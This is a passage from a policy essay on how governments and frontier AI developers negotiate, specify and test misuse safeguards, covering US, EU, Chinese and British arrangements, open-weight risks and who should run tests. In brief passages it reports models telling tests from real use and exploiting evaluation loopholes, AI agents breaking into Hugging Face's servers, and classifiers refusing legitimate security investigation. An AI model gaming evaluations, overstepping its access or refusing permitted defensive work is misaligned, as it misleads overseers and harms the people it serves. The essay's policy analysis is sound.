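Seven of the arrangements described so far let officials shape a safeguard or choose which models to examine. The first table compares what the officials specified in writing, and the second compares how it is checked.

| Case | Who wrote the requirement | Design, result or process | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear classifier, US | Energy Department experts listed indicators; Anthropic built the classifier | Result, without a pass mark | Share of about 300 test prompts labelled correctly |
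| Fable 5 order, US | Commerce Secretary, in letters to one company | None published; in practice, a fix for one bypass | Over 99% of attempts with that bypass blocked, by Anthropic's count |
| Executive Order 14409, US | NSA and other agencies | None for safeguards; a capability threshold selects models for review | Classified hacking benchmark |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Legislatures; developers fill in the content | Process | The developer's own commitments |
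| EU code of practice | Independent experts, after comments from developers | Mostly process | "Sufficiently robust", with no number |
| China's GB/T 45654 | National committee, with companies among the drafters | Result | At least 95% of forbidden questions refused, and at most 5% of permitted ones |
| Britain's Technology Notices | Minister, on Ofcom's advice | Process for the toolmaker, design for the platform | Score for the quality of the maker's evidence |

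| Case | Who tests | Are the criteria public? | How the rule changes | What follows failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear classifier | Anthropic, with officials checking the labels | No | By agreement | Anthropic adjusts the classifier |
| Fable 5 order | Anthropic and CAISI | No | By a new letter | The export control can return |
| Executive Order 14409 | Government agencies | No | Unknown | No stated penalty |
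| State laws | Developer; outside auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Yes, in each developer's framework | Developer revises its framework | Civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation in California |
| EU code | Developer and outsiders; the Commission may evaluate | Yes | With the state of the art | No release under the code; orders and fines under the AI Act |
| GB/T 45654 | Provider, then local officials | The standard is, but the officials' questions are not | By a new edition | The filing stalls |
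| Technology Notices | Toolmaker; Ofcom audits the evidence | Yes | Minister publishes new standards | Ofcom cannot require the product |

Only the British notice would require a company to run a particular detection product. Only China publishes pass marks for both kinds of error, and its test questions are mostly political. For weapons and hacking, no government has yet combined a public pass mark with an independent test. The European wording is closer to what *From Principles to Rules* (2024) calls principle-based regulation, such as a requirement that "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure".

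The rules agree most on who produces the evidence, which is usually the company being tested. In November, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations that would change this by having the state set baseline standards. Licensed verifiers would then turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The legislature would have to approve the recommendations.

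### Reasons to prescribe a design

Some developers protect their models much less well than others. A government could set a common floor without requiring every developer to use the kind of classifier that the best ones already run. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) proposes such a floor, called the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which specifies the attacks to stop but not the classifier to use. A developer meets it by deploying reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards against a designated set of easily available jailbreaks, for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Several frontier models fall short.

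A prescribed design would also leave developers less room to grade themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer at 10% on numerical targets for its safeguards because its framework mentioned a "high overall recall rate" without giving a number. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites a review in which no developer's model report met standard criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests.

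Developers' tests of their own safeguards can be very inaccurate. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of defences meant to survive hostile retraining of a model. The builders often reported that their defences withstood thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but outside testers found that the best withstood several hundred.

A design rule would only partly solve this, because someone still has to test whether the required classifier works, and if the developer does that, it is again evaluating its own work. Independent testing is a more direct remedy, provided the testers really are independent. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic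 releases*. The November recommendations suggest that state officials could assign auditors to companies.

Prescription makes the most sense when officials know about a specific flaw with an obvious fix, because they can order the fix at once without spending months on a general test. In that situation, a design standard and a performance standard are nearly the same. The Regulatory Review quotes the White House budget office as calling it "misleading and inappropriate" to label a rule a performance standard if there is only one feasible way to meet it.

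If an attack has several possible fixes, officials can name the attack and let the developer choose the fix. Orders should expire, whether they specify an attack or a fix. Anthropic relaxed its strict rule on searching for software flaws after about two months, and a regulation with the same content would probably have lasted much longer.

### Reasons to leave the design open

Designs go out of date quickly, as Anthropic's first classifier did. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem as an evidence dilemma, in which governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. The paper favours California's approach, where developers design their own safeguards and officials verify the developers' claims.

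Supporters of design rules can reply that officials could revise a design kept in an annex. But China's committee took 14 months to get from its final technical document to the national standard, which is too slow if the best design changes every year. Tests also go out of date, and FAR.AI already expects to update its own standard, but a regulator can add a new jailbreak to a test without making developers whose safeguards already block it rebuild anything.

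A second objection is that a shared design could fail everywhere at once. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn of correlated and cascading failures when many applications rely on a few open base models. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. Their warning is about base models, so it only suggests that shared classifiers could fail in the same way.

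Suppose that five developers sell equally capable models and that a new jailbreak has a 10% chance of defeating any given classifier. An attacker needs only one model, and the chance that the jailbreak works on at least one is 10% if the developers share a classifier, but 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, if they use five unrelated ones. Using unrelated classifiers does reduce the chance that the jailbreak works on all five models, from 10% to 1 in 100,000.

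Variety may therefore make misuse easier. It mostly protects customers, who can keep using the other four models if officials take a broken one offline. A shared classifier would also attract more attackers, so its chance of failing would probably rise above 10%. Which effect is larger depends on how good the shared classifier is, and nobody seems to have measured that for a classifier required by law.

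A published design might also help attackers. Anthropic has published the architecture of two generations of its classifiers, so it evidently thinks the general design reveals little that attackers could use. Test prompts and lists of known weaknesses are more sensitive. Officials could publish the performance target and keep the prompts secret, much as De Mooy proposes for the federal review. They could keep less secret under a detailed design standard, which gives performance standards a modest advantage.

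### What happens when firms aim at a test

The last objection is that a fixed test encourages developers to train for it. This is mainly a problem for performance standards, though a regulator who prescribed a classifier would probably want to test it too.

The legal scholar Cary Coglianese collects examples from other industries in The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017). Volkswagen cheated to evade the US limit on nitrogen oxides for seven years. Air bag makers did what regulators had asked, but the crash test used only dummies the size of an average man, and the air bags turned out to endanger children and smaller adults.

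Tse and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A developer could therefore get a misleadingly good result without anyone at the company intending it.

Coglianese's example of child-resistant packaging may be the most useful one for classifiers. US regulators first required containers that children could not easily open. Many adults couldn't open them easily either, so some left their aspirin bottles open, which made it easier for children to poison themselves. Years later, regulators also required that adults be able to open the containers.

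Something similar happened at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers. Claude Opus and Fable refused to help with some of the investigation because their safeguards misclassified reverse engineering as an attack. Hugging Face used open-weight models for the work, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A strict classifier had sent a legitimate user to models whose safeguards anyone can remove, so limiting false positives is a security measure as well as a convenience for users.

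New Zealand's building rules show how much a poorly monitored performance standard can cost. The country adopted performance-based rules in the early 1990s, and many homes built under them leaked. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, cite an estimate of $11.3 billion for the resulting liability. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* puts part of the blame on local authorities that applied the rules separately, with weak feedback about what was going wrong. According to *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, the government brought in a more conservative but still performance-based system in 2004.

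A harmful request that gets past a classifier may never be discovered, whereas a leaking wall eventually shows a stain. A performance standard for classifiers would therefore need much better monitoring than New Zealand had. These cases are all failures, so they can't show how often performance standards work. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) does not oppose such standards but wants regulators to examine the alternatives just as carefully.

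On this evidence, I think regulators should usually specify results, keep some of the test questions hidden, and set a limit on false positives. Design orders seem best kept for known flaws that need a quick fix.

### Open-weight models

Account checks, bans, monitoring and required classifiers mostly fail on open-weight models. A classifier bundled with the model can still prevent accidental misuse and give honest companies something to build on, but it won't stop a determined attacker.

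Tse and colleagues divide potential attackers into four groups, from ordinary users to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. When a model's weights are open, a professional team can remove its safeguards and publish the altered version for ordinary users to download, so standard-setters have to assume the most capable team that might share its work. For a hosted model, they can reasonably assume a novice attacker for some harms.

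Several requirements still make sense because they apply before release or to somebody other than the user:

- The developer filters dangerous material out of the training data.
- Before release, testers with full access try to undo the safeguards and measure what the altered model can do.
- The developer releases the model in stages. Z.AI says that it gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners first, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.
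- Websites that host models check who is uploading or downloading the riskiest ones. This is imperfect because restrictions on the original model often disappear from altered copies.

The second requirement matters most at present, because safeguards trained into the weights are weak. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. Every model, including five with extra defences, lost its safeguards to at least one kind while keeping most of its general ability. The models tested were small, with at most about eight billion weights, but given this result, regulators have little reason to accept refusal training as the main safeguard.

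Filtering the training data looks more promising. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that filtering out material related to biological threats kept models from acquiring that knowledge during up to 10,000 steps of hostile training. The researchers were testing their own method, though, and outsiders have found other defences much weaker than their inventors claimed. A filtered model can also use dangerous information it gets later, for example through a search tool. Filtering would probably be harder for hacking than for biology, because much of what an attacker needs to know is ordinary programming.

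If the safeguards fail the test, the remaining option is to restrict the release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) finds that government bodies recognise restricted release as one of the strongest safeguards but have no clear procedure for deciding when to use it. The US review reportedly exempts American open-weight models.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests considering marginal risk when deciding how strict the rules should be, meaning how much a release adds to the risk from existing models and other technology. Tse and colleagues would require the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the best closed models, and lighter measures for those well behind them. They would also set the danger threshold lower for an open model than for a closed one, because the developer can't add protection to an open model later.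 Both ideas are reasonable, but many releases that each add a little risk can together add a lot.

More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July urging governments not to ban open weights, partly because defenders need capable models. Hugging Face's investigation supports the point about defenders, but it doesn't show that every model should be open. A pre-release test would still allow most releases.

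### Seven fields for a usable standard

No government has published a frontier AI standard that covers everything in the table below. The table combines elements of the cases and research above, and all its numbers are invented.

| Field | Hosted model, hacking | Open-weight model, biology |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Working exploits for unpatched flaws in widely used software | Practical help with making a dangerous pathogen |
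| Attacker assumed | A skilled individual with several accounts | A professional team that can retrain the model and share it |
| Detection target | Block at least 99% of harmful prompts that the developer has not seen | After tampering, the model helps no more than tools available on a stated date |
| Limit on false positives | 0.5% of ordinary coding sessions and 5% of defensive security sessions | A 2% loss of ability on ordinary biology tasks |
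| Test effort | 500 expert hours without a universal jailbreak, with classifier scores visible and bans off | A stated budget of computing power and expert time for undoing the safeguards |
| Retest trigger | A new model, new tools, a changed classifier or a published jailbreak | A new version or a more open form of release |
| Deadline for fixes | Containment in 24 hours and repair in 30 days | Before release; afterwards, a warning to users and hosting sites within 24 hours |

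In the open-weight column, a limit on what the altered model can do takes the place of a detection target, because there is no classifier. The equivalent of a false positive is useful knowledge that the developer removed along with the dangerous material.

A hosted model needs a separate limit on wrongful blocks in security work, because the overall error rate can be low even when many defenders are blocked. The standard would also have to set sample sizes. To show with 95% confidence that a classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.5% of coding sessions, a tester would need to run about 600 harmless sessions with none blocked.

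Tse and colleagues suggest retesting the affected parts of a model after a material change to its training data, later training, architecture, tools or form of release. A standard for hosted models should also require a retest after changes to the classifier or its threshold.

The deadline for fixing a flaw should start when the developer learns of it, and outside researchers should be able to report flaws directly to the regulator so that there is a record of the date. California's November recommendations would cut the time for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Officials would learn of problems sooner, but the shorter reporting deadline would not require developers to fix them by a set date.

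## How governments and developers reached terms

No government has a complete standard for frontier safeguards yet, so officials and developers have settled many of the details by bargaining, mostly in private.

| Case | What each side could withhold | What they exchanged | Who checked the result | If the developer breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear classifier | Energy Department: classified knowledge. Anthropic: its model and engineers | A list of warning signs, for a working classifier | Department staff, using Anthropic's test results | No stated penalty |
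| Fable 5 talks | Commerce: permission to serve foreigners. Anthropic: the repair, and early access to later models | A new classifier and promises about later releases, for an end to the export control | Anthropic and CAISI | The export control can return |
| GPT-5.6 release | Officials: support for a wider release. OpenAI: early access to the model | A preview limited to about 20 partners, for that support | Not published | No stated penalty |
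| EU code | Commission: an easier way to show compliance. Developers: their signatures | Reports and outside tests, for a say in the drafting and a choice of safeguards | Developers and outsiders; the AI Office can evaluate | Orders and fines, if the developer has also broken the AI Act |
| Chinese registration | Regulator: acceptance of the filing. Company: very little | Changes to the chatbot's answers, for permission to launch | Local officials, with their own questions | The standard itself sets no penalty |

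### Who pays for delay

The export control cost Anthropic sales every day it lasted. If a model earns $10 million a day and a court would take 60 days to strike down an order against it, the developer would lose $600 million by fighting, even if it were certain to win. A stricter classifier that drives away 2% of sales would cost $73 million a year, so the developer would accept it even if it thought the order unlawful and the classifier pointless. Some customers would switch to the developer's older models, but those models would have to recover nearly 90% of the lost sales before fighting cost less than a year of using the classifier.

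A developer's agreement is weak evidence that a safeguard was needed. When Anthropic announced the new classifier, it still maintained that Amazon's technique "only involved routine defensive cybersecurity work". According to thezvi, in *AI #173*, officials telephoned Dario Amodei before the order, and he explained why he saw no need to shut the model down. His staff were in Washington by the following Monday.

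The shutdown may also have changed what OpenAI would accept. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that in April the company argued against restricting powerful cyber models to a small group of approved partners. Two weeks after Anthropic lost both its new models, OpenAI agreed to such a restriction on GPT-5.6. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials before the shutdown, so the shutdown doesn't explain the whole relationship, but it must have made refusing look riskier.

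In Europe, delay usually favours the developer, which can keep selling its model while the AI Office asks questions. A Chinese company waiting to register has nothing on sale yet, so every extra round of testing postpones its first sales. Neither side in the nuclear project faced this kind of time pressure, and the work took 16 months from the first tests to the announcement.

### Who knew more about the safeguard

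The negotiation between the Energy Department and Anthropic was probably the most balanced of the five, because each side needed the other's knowledge. The department knew which details would help someone build a nuclear weapon, and Anthropic knew how to build a classifier. In the Fable 5 talks, officials had Amazon's report, but Anthropic had the model, the classifier and the engineers who could change it.

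A government that can't run its own tests will struggle to judge a developer's fix. Suppose officials ask for a fix and the developer can build either of two classifiers. One recognises only the reported prompts and interrupts few customers, while the other stops a whole family of attacks but interrupts more ordinary work. If officials can test only with the reported prompts, both classifiers will pass, and the developer has an incentive to deliver the less disruptive one. Someone on the government's side has to write new attacks to tell the two classifiers apart.

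CAISI could do that for Lutnick, although the public knows CAISI's verdict only through Anthropic. Chinese officials get some independence more easily by keeping their questions secret, so companies can't prepare for the exact test. The European AI Office has the legal power to demand access but few staff to use it.

Officials who know less may also ask for something that nobody can deliver without side effects. thezvi thought the demand to "fix" Fable 5 was impossible to meet, because a model that can repair insecure code can also reveal where the flaw was. He thought the only options were to stop blocking such requests or to remove much of the model's coding ability. He was too pessimistic about the reported technique, which the new classifier did block. But the classifier also interrupted routine coding more often, and in September Anthropic allowed searches of source code, which is close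 to his first option.

### Enforcing a promise

The penalty Lutnick named, taking Fable offline again, is too large for most breaches. If Anthropic reported a jailbreak a week late, officials would probably overlook the delay. The Commission can impose small or large fines, so developers have more reason to take them seriously for lesser failures.

Anthropic had even less hold over the government, because officials decided when it had done enough for them to lift the restrictions.

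### What the companies want

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all now accept some compulsory testing. They disagree mainly about who should run it and whether a failed test should stop a release.

In June, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for mandatory third-party tests and wrote that the government should be able "to block or deter deployment" of models with unacceptable risks, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. Two days later, the government restricted Fable 5. Anthropic objected that such a power should be exercised through a "statutory process" based on technical facts.

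In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on AI systems improving their successors, and a pace of development tied to safeguards. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, government agencies or licensed third parties would do the testing and could block a model. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he also wants states to be free to exceed the federal rules, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply. Anthropic's own draft bill is more cautious, requiring the Commerce Department to persuade a judge before it could block a model.

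OpenAI would give the tester less power. Its June blueprint would require CAISI evaluations of the most capable models, but the Institute for Security and Technology points out that the evaluator could not block deployment. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* says the federal government should lead the testing because no state can fully match its expertise and access. In September Lehane called for independent assessments and for requiring developers to monitor models for misaligned behaviour and show that their safeguards are effective. He also announced support for several California bills, including some that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse, citing the recent jump in capabilities.

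Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a new standards body in July. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes it as modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which brokers fund and the US government oversees. AI companies would fund the body, but independent technical experts would hold most board seats. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States.

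Meta refused to sign the European code but signed the White House accord, which has no legal force. This suggests that Meta prefers looser commitments, but it doesn't show which mandatory test, if any, Meta would accept.

### Where the proposals favour their authors

The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI described how federal law should override state law in much more detail than how to measure risk, set thresholds or choose assessors. If Congress followed the same priorities, developers could escape state rules before the federal tests worked. OpenAI also asked California in August to strengthen its existing AI law. An expert told Fortune (2026) that preventing a catastrophe might be only part of the company's motive.

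Hassabis would give industry representatives seats on the body that tests their models. His proposal would also cover frontier models from any country, open or closed, including open-weight models that the current federal review reportedly exempts. There is a good safety argument for including them, but doing so would also remove an advantage that some of Google's rivals now have.

Amodei wants to stop chip shipments to China, cut off China's remote access to data centres and act more firmly against distillation. All three would hinder Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would be easier for it to adopt than for a company starting from nothing.

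Compliance costs can protect large companies even if nobody designs the rules that way. An audit that costs $20 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion, but 10% for one earning $200 million. Lehane would limit the rules to the "handful" of laboratories at the frontier, which would spare small developers this cost until they approach the frontier themselves.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation gets it accused of regulatory capture, or bending the rules to serve itself. Some of his proposals would clearly cost Anthropic money, especially continued liability and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to improve later ones. But Anthropic plans to try a voluntary wait of 14 days.

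The companies' plans to sell shares give them another motive. Experts told the Associated Press that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be courting the public and setting the terms of their own safety protocols as they prepared for the sales, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026). Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present dangers such as military AI. If companies help decide what a negotiation covers, they can leave out the safeguards they least want to discuss.

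### Civil-society groups and open-model developers

Anthropic's November position on state law matches that of the coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation. Hassabis's industry-funded body would be harder to reconcile with the coalition's demand that AI companies not write the standards.

Kevin Frazier of the libertarian Cato Institute worries less about how strict the rules are than about how officials apply them. He criticised decisions by "a few actors taking action behind closed doors", in a passage that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes with approval in *What Washington must do*.

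Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese open-model developer Zhipu (Z.AI), argues that security comes from broad access, not technological barriers. But Zhipu gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners before publishing the weights, so in practice it accepts some temporary barriers. OpenAI, which mainly sells closed models, signed the July letter supporting open weights. OpenAI's Lehane warns against frontier safety rules that become "open-weights policy by another name", which puts the company at odds with Hassabis on whether open models should face the same tests as closed ones.

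### Risks and advantages of private bargaining

Private talks can be quick. Anthropic and Commerce took 18 days to agree on a new classifier and restore both models, far less time than China's committee took to finish its national standard. Private talks also let the parties discuss sensitive details, such as a working jailbreak, without revealing them to attackers. The Energy Department could hardly have shared its indicators at a public hearing. The parties can also tailor the fix to one model's weaknesses.

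The greatest risk is unequal treatment. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described the result as an "ad hoc regulatory environment". Marcus noted that the order helped OpenAI, whose president, Greg Brockman, is a major Trump donor, and called the decision arbitrary and "maybe even corrupt". The benefit to OpenAI does not show that officials acted to help it. Dean Ball, who helped the Trump administration set its AI policy, could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic" or came from extreme concern about national security (quoted in thezvi's *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*). A published rule would have made it easier to tell why officials acted.

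Capture can also develop through cooperation that is useful to both sides. Anthropic says it worked with the government for ten weeks as officials developed the approach in the June executive order. CAISI, which has a small budget and must judge Anthropic's safeguards, could come to rely on the staff and computing power the company promised in June. Refusing the help would leave CAISI less able to test those safeguards, so public funding is probably the better remedy.

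Officials could also use a shutdown to win concessions on other issues. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models when Commerce restricted Fable 5. There is no public evidence that officials raised that dispute in the talks, but outsiders can't rule it out without a full record.

Most of the advantages of confidential negotiation come from letting engineers exchange technical details privately. The dangers come mainly from keeping secret the decision to restrict a model and the terms for releasing it, which officials could explain publicly without revealing any jailbreaks.

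### Proposed remedies

Marcus asked why Anthropic got less than 24 hours to respond rather than, say, 72. Three days would not have been enough to train and test a new classifier, but CAISI could have used them to test whether the bypass worked on harder tasks, which was the main technical question. The FRONTIER Act's notice requirement would normally create such a delay, and De Mooy's time limit would keep pre-release reviews from dragging on.

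Anthropic wants strong regulation "applied equally across frontier model developers". Officials could do this by testing a reported jailbreak on every comparable model before restricting any one of them, much as the Center for a New American Security proposed in June. The tests would show whether one product is unusually dangerous or the whole industry shares the weakness.

Representative Lori Trahan proposed that the government accredit private organisations to work inside the laboratories, assess their safety practices and call in federal and state enforcers when a company fell short (thezvi, in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, reproduces her statement). Officials could then rely less on developers' own evidence. Amodei's embedded evaluators would have similar access. Either arrangement would work better if the company could not choose, pay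 or dismiss its evaluators. Trahan would also stop the most powerful laboratories from silencing whistleblowers, who might be the only people to know that a company had quietly loosened a classifier after the talks.

None of this automatically makes a settlement public. Lutnick's letters became public through the press, and the terms of the GPT-5.6 preview partly through a leaked memo. The European Commission's power to make a developer's commitments binding by formal decision is a better model, provided the Commission publishes them and keeps only the attack details confidential.
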